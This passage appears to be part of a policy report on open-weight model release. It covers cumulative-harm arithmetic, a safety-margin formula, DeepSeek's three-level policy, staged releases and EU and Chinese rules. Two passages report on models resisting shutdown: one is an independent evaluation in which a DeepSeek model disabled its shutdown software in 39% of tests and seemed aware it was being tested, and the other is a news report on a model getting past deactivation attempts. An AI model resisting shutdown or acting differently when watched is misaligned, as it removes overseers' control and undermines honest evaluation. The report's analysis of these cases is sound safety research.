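| Releases | Defences don't improve (d = 1) | Defences remove 5% each time (d = 0.95) | Defences remove 8% each time (d = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 159 | 117 | 96 |
| 12 | 252 | 136 | 93 |
| 18 | 400 | 159 | 89 |

Without better defences, yearly harm quadruples after 18 releases, even though each one passed the test. An absolute limit of 150 would have stopped the sixth release. If defences remove 8% of the harm with each release, the total falls slowly. The rule is therefore safe only if defenders keep pace with developers, which no single developer can ensure.

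If two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release adds almost no harm, given the other's. Both then publish, and together the releases add as much harm as either would have added by itself. The marginal comparison measures only what one company would achieve by holding back alone, so a government that can restrain both companies needs to know the combined effect of their releases.

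One remedy is to compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date, so that earlier releases don't raise the baseline. Tse and colleagues instead recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold. They also recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. That could become too lenient as the frontier advances, because a model far behind the best may still be dangerous.

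An absolute limit has the opposite weakness. Once somebody has published a model above the limit, blocking a similar one loses its benefits and may prevent little harm. A sensible rule would use both measures, the absolute level to judge how dangerous the situation has become and the marginal comparison to judge how much blocking another release would help.

### The industry letter and its critics

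The public dispute over open weights is also about whether defences can keep pace. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports, but argued that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers have, and that openness increases transparency and helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.

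Anthropic did not sign. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The essay adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support may soon exclude the most capable ones. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the processors that open models run on.

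Astral Codex Ten says that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on banning open weights, and it identifies none that makes opposition to them central to its campaigning. The essay presents criminal misuse of open models as a greater concern than those models seizing power. It argues that if the best closed models reliably did what people intended, they would give the world about six months to prepare for a dangerous open one.

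Tse and colleagues accept the letter's point that open weights can strengthen defences, but think the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them. Equal access may not be enough for defenders. An attacker needs only one weakness and can start searching the day the weights appear, while a defender has to find the weakness, write a repair and persuade users to install it. Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders also have an advantage, because they have better access to their own systems and can watch them for signs of attack.

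The letter's argument is strongest when defenders can act on a new model's abilities before its weights are public. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August 2026.

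## Safety margins, staged releases and duties after release

A developer that expects other people to improve its model after release has to forecast what the model may become, as well as measure what it can do on the day of the test. Some developers now leave a margin for error, release models in stages or hold back dangerous abilities, and governments are adding duties that continue after release.

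### Leaving room for later gains

Suppose a developer scores its model on a scale of dangerous ability, where T is the level it judges dangerous. (In the earlier formulas, T stood for attackers' methods.) The developer should publish the weights only if

C + e + G(H) ≤ T

C is the score of the most capable version the developer can make by worst-case fine-tuning. The elicitation gap, e, is the extra ability that people could already draw out with existing methods but the developer missed. G(H) is the gain that other people will add over the next H years with new training methods, better scaffolding and cheaper computing. The safety margin is e + G(H), the minimum distance the developer has to leave between C and T.

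In a hypothetical case where C = 82, e = 4 and T = 100, 14 points are left for later gains. If outsiders improve the model by a steady 8 points a year, it passes over a year and a half, when it reaches 98, but fails over two and a half years, when it reaches 106.

The gains may also level off. Suppose that

G(H) = 15(1 − exp(−H))

where exp(−H) is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. On this curve most of the gain comes early, and the total never exceeds 15 points. After two and a half years the model stands at 99.8 and passes.

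| Years after release (H) | Score with a steady gain | Score with a gain that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| 1 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| 1.5 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| 2.5 | 106.0 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 126.0 | 100.9 |

After 18 months the two curves differ by about 0.3 points, much less than the ordinary variation between runs of the same test. A developer that had followed a similar model for that long would still not know which curve the model was on. A year later, one curve is just inside the limit and the other is 6 points over it.

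The verdict therefore depends on the shape of G, which nobody has measured well. The large gains that Wei and colleagues got for less than $36 mostly belong in e, because the methods already existed. DeepSeek's improvement of the Qwen models belongs partly in G, but it is a single jump, and it was in mathematics and science rather than weapons. The gain may often come in jumps like this, with little change for a year and then 20 points when somebody invents a new kind of training, and an average yearly rate would then be a poor guide.

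Given this uncertainty, a developer shouldn't rely only on its most likely forecast. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the gains will level off and a 10% chance that they will be steady. Under the likelier forecast, the model passes the margin rule for a period of two and a half years, but it still has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous in that time. In the earlier two-period example, publishing a model that might cause severe harm was better than waiting only if the probability of danger was below 3.4%. The comparison is loose because the danger in that example existed from the start, and a danger that appears later does less harm in total. Still, a developer can pass the margin rule on its most likely forecast and be taking too large a risk.

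One developer's safety framework, posted by METR (2025), bases its safety margins on the level of uncertainty. The margin should probably be wide for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for these models than for hosted ones, because the estimates depend on whether safety training survives further fine-tuning.

The forecast horizon H is also hard to choose. Nobody can withdraw the weights, so in principle the forecast should cover the whole period in which anyone might use them. On the curve that levels off, the model passes 100 after about 2.7 years and stays above it. But if rivals will publish equally capable models within a year, this model adds little harm after that, and its developer has some reason to set H at one year. Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so a short horizon shares the weakness of any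 rule based on marginal risk.

The dangerous level, T, can also change. If better defences raised T by 3 points a year, the model with steady gains would stay below it for 2.8 years instead of 1.75. Cheaper hardware could lower T by giving more people the same ability.

Rearranging the rule gives a limit on measured capability, C. A developer that ignored later gains would publish any model with C up to 96. Allowing for a steady gain over a horizon of two and a half years lowers the limit to 76. This stricter gate would block many models that are harmless on the day of the test.

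### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect society on a large scale. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

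DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model through its website or API. For each risk area, it then compares the model with existing ones and assigns each planned release one of three levels.

| Level | Ability compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after the normal safety assessment |
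| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the model is to a red line, strict safeguards, tests without the online service's filters, and approval by an ethics committee. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

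L3 comes closest to the margin rule, since it requires a distance between the estimated risk and the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. But the company records that margin internally, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), so outsiders can't see how large it is. OpenAI likewise kept its thresholds for gpt-oss private. 程 considers quantifying the margin an unsolved problem for the whole industry. As the press describes the policy, the margin also doesn't explicitly allow for what others may add later.

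L1 is more permissive than it looks because a model qualifies if it is weaker than the best open-weight model in the area, and that standard rises whenever any company publishes a stronger one. If a rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at L1 without the red-line analysis. DeepSeek's risk estimates partly address this because, according to 程, they have to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

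Another weakness is that DeepSeek tests models with the refusals they learned in training still in place. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model DeepSeek intends to publish must undergo tests without the filters of its online service, whereas IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists these tests as a condition of L2. Testing without the filters is better than testing with them, because they don't come with the weights. But leaving the refusals in place makes these tests much weaker than malicious fine-tuning.

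刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to do so. This distinction is useful for a served model but less reassuring for published weights, because anyone can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the version of V4 Pro it had released in August 2026, and promised not to alter or veto the findings. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that this version was substantially safer than the one from April, but that the improvement came from safeguards that technically skilled users could get around. The assessment appeared in late November, more than three months after the release it covered, so it could inform only later release decisions.

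If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. All three are possible only before publication. The company says that after release it will follow public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems through a published contact.

The policy's enforcement depends on DeepSeek itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep to voluntary safety rules when these conflict with their commercial interests.

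### Zones, triggers and the release of Inkling

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues want developers to consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. They recommend a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a served model with the same ability, because the served model's provider can contain part of the risk with filters and bans.

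The result places a model in one of three zones. The developer can publish a green model in full if the risk is also broadly acceptable for versions that others might make by removing its safeguards or fine-tuning it for harm. A yellow model needs further protection, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers only, or a period of hosted access while the developer considers publishing it. The developer suspends the release of a red model.

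The green condition is stricter than DeepSeek's L1 because it covers altered versions regardless of what rivals have published. But the framework doesn't give a formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could examine the same model and put it in different zones. The framework allows for such differences when developers tolerate different amounts of risk.

Under the framework, a developer should also retest the affected parts after a material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the model's tools and agent abilities, or the way the model is released. This rule would stop a company from relying on tests of a served model when it decides to publish the weights. The rule is much less useful once the weights are out, because other people then make most of the changes and don't have to tell the developer.

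A developer could still retest an old model when somebody invents a better training method. Tse and colleagues say that if the results put the model in the red zone, the wider ecosystem would have to respond. Companies might, for example, fix the software that the model had learned to attack. A retest can therefore give defenders more time, even though the released model can't be recalled.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 with internal evaluations, outside testers and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out their most dangerous abilities. The internal tests covered knowledge of dangerous subjects and the ability to apply it. One set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking risks, Apollo Research looked for scheming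 and sabotage, Scale AI tried to make the models break their rules, and Handshake AI tested how they treated vulnerable users.

In the internal tests, both models scored in line with other open-weight models, which was part of the company's case for publishing them. The company also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit.

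This comparison partly avoids the need to forecast G. If a public model already has the same abilities, a new fine-tuning method will probably improve both models and leave the gap between them small. The argument fails if the new model is easier to improve than its rivals, which is why the question about customisation matters. The comparison also does not show whether the whole group of models is becoming dangerous. It is a reasonable basis for publishing a model behind the frontier, but the developer of the world's most capable model would have nothing to compare it with and would have to estimate the gains directly.

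### What each stage of a release can reveal

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and can stop at any point before the last step. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for both defence and attack. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened wider access, including an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this release as an example, so the description comes from an interested party.

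Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in stages, whatever its reasons, launching the model on 16 July 2026 and releasing the weights on 27 July. The Wire China reports that within a day of the launch, Kimi K3 had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for website coding. A company that has just had such a success with a model it has already presented as open-weight is under strong pressure to release the weights. Stages work as gates only if the developer is prepared to stop, and it is more likely to stop if it decides beforehand which findings would make it cancel the release.

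Each stage can reveal something different.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Whether specialists can use the model for attacks, and which weaknesses defenders should repair first | Change or cancel the release |
| API | How ordinary users and attackers behave, which prompts defeat the safeguards, and how the model performs with many kinds of scaffolding | Add filters, ban users or withdraw the model |
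| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers train the model to do, and how easily training weakens its refusals | Block training jobs or close the service |
| Published weights | What people do on their own hardware, with no provider watching and over several years | Warn others and change future releases |

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model through an API alone. In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 with no special access and no funding from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model, when warned of imminent shutdown, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so the figures may not match its behaviour in normal use.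 A provider that learns of such a flaw before releasing the weights can retrain the model first.

Under the margin rule, these early stages mainly help the developer check e, its allowance for missed ability. Suppose the developer allowed 4 points, and API users then find a prompting method that raises the model's score from 82 to 85. The gain is within the allowance, so the developer's decision can stand. If they raise the score to 92, the allowance was too small, and the developer can cancel the upload.

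A short stage gives hardly any information about G. Kimi K3 spent eleven days as a served model. At a steady gain of 8 points a year, outsiders would have improved it by about a quarter of a point in that time. In the invented example, the two curves separate clearly only after about two years. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a company that waited two years would usually be publishing an obsolete model. Evidence about G therefore has to come mostly from older models whose weights have been public for years.

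Releasing a model gives its developer only imperfect evidence of misuse, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as altered versions on public sites and patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. A developer can also mark the weights or their output so that others can trace them, but people can remove these marks with some effort. The most careful attackers will leave the fewest signs, so the absence of reported misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe.

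Staging also has a drawback for defenders. Thinking Machines points out that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It wants the stages to move fast enough for the lessons to remain relevant. Withholding the weights for a month may be very useful if security teams spend that time repairing their systems, but withholding them for a year is mostly a loss if nobody acts on the findings.

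### Models with less ability or without weights

Some companies now limit what they release. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

Reducing a dangerous ability leaves more room for later gains if it lowers C. Because C is the score after worst-case fine-tuning, the reduction counts only to the extent that fine-tuning can't undo it. Suppose a developer trains its model to do badly at hacking, and its score drops from 82 to 60. If a few hours of fine-tuning bring the score back to 82, the released model looks safer but is as dangerous as before. If the same fine-tuning brings it back only to 70, the developer has gained 12 points of margin. A company that announces a reduced model should report its scores both before and after such fine-tuning.

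Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up better than adding safeguards later. This approach is difficult to apply to hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill that customers want. Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, and calls this an active research question.

Even a successful reduction may not last. A model that is good at programming can learn hacking from new examples, including a stronger model's answers. In the margin rule, a cut in C may therefore be partly offset by a larger G. The reduction still helps if it makes attacks harder for a year or two while defenders improve.

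Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, avoids this problem as long as they stay secret, but it also loses the benefits of open weights.

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, the Act's Code of Practice requires an open model's developer to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model with cybersecurity measures.

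Some of these duties fit open weights badly. Cybersecurity protects the weights from theft only until the developer publishes them. Incident reporting still makes sense, but the developer of a published model will often learn of an incident from the news, if investigators can identify the model. Companies that sign the Code also commit to leaving a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. These two allowances are e and G(H) in the margin rule, but the Code gives no method for estimating them.

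People who modify a model can also become responsible under the Act. A modifier counts as the model's provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The alterations that worry critics most would fall far below the legal threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore missing biological knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. For a model of fixed size, computing power is roughly proportional to tokens, so the threshold is more than 500 times higher. Suppressing a model's refusals can require no training. Several people could also change a model greatly by each adding a little training in turn, without any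 of them crossing the threshold.

A law firm that trains a model on its contracts shouldn't have to test it for biological weapons, but a low threshold would require that of thousands of small companies and hobbyists. Even with a low threshold, regulators would have trouble finding the anonymous uploaders who strip safeguards on purpose. A high threshold avoids burdening small modifiers but leaves a gap in accountability, because the developer did not make the dangerous version and the modifier did too little training to count as a provider. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

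The Act also allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective when the provider serves the model itself, but a developer that has published the weights could do little more than delete its own upload.

China's proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure would act earlier. If the final rules treated an upload to a public website as an export, they would add a government gate before publication, and the recent decisions by Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba suggest that even a draft can influence companies. The ban would give the authorities no power over models already abroad. The rules may also change, since Beijing wants both openness and control. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping's July speech both encouraged open source and called for AI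 to remain secure and controllable. In August, Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

Chinese standards also address what happens after a model is downloaded. Tse and colleagues report that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Such instructions may help a company that wants to use a model safely, but people who intend to misuse one will ignore them.

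None of these duties restores the control that a provider has over a served model, but they can make developers more careful before release, because a company that expects to answer for later incidents has more reason to leave a wide margin. They can also improve the next forecast if incident reports show how quickly misuse of a published model grows. A duty to retest old models every year with the newest methods would improve forecasts more than most of the present rules do. It would require no cooperation from the people who hold the copies and would gradually supply the measurements of G that developers now lack.
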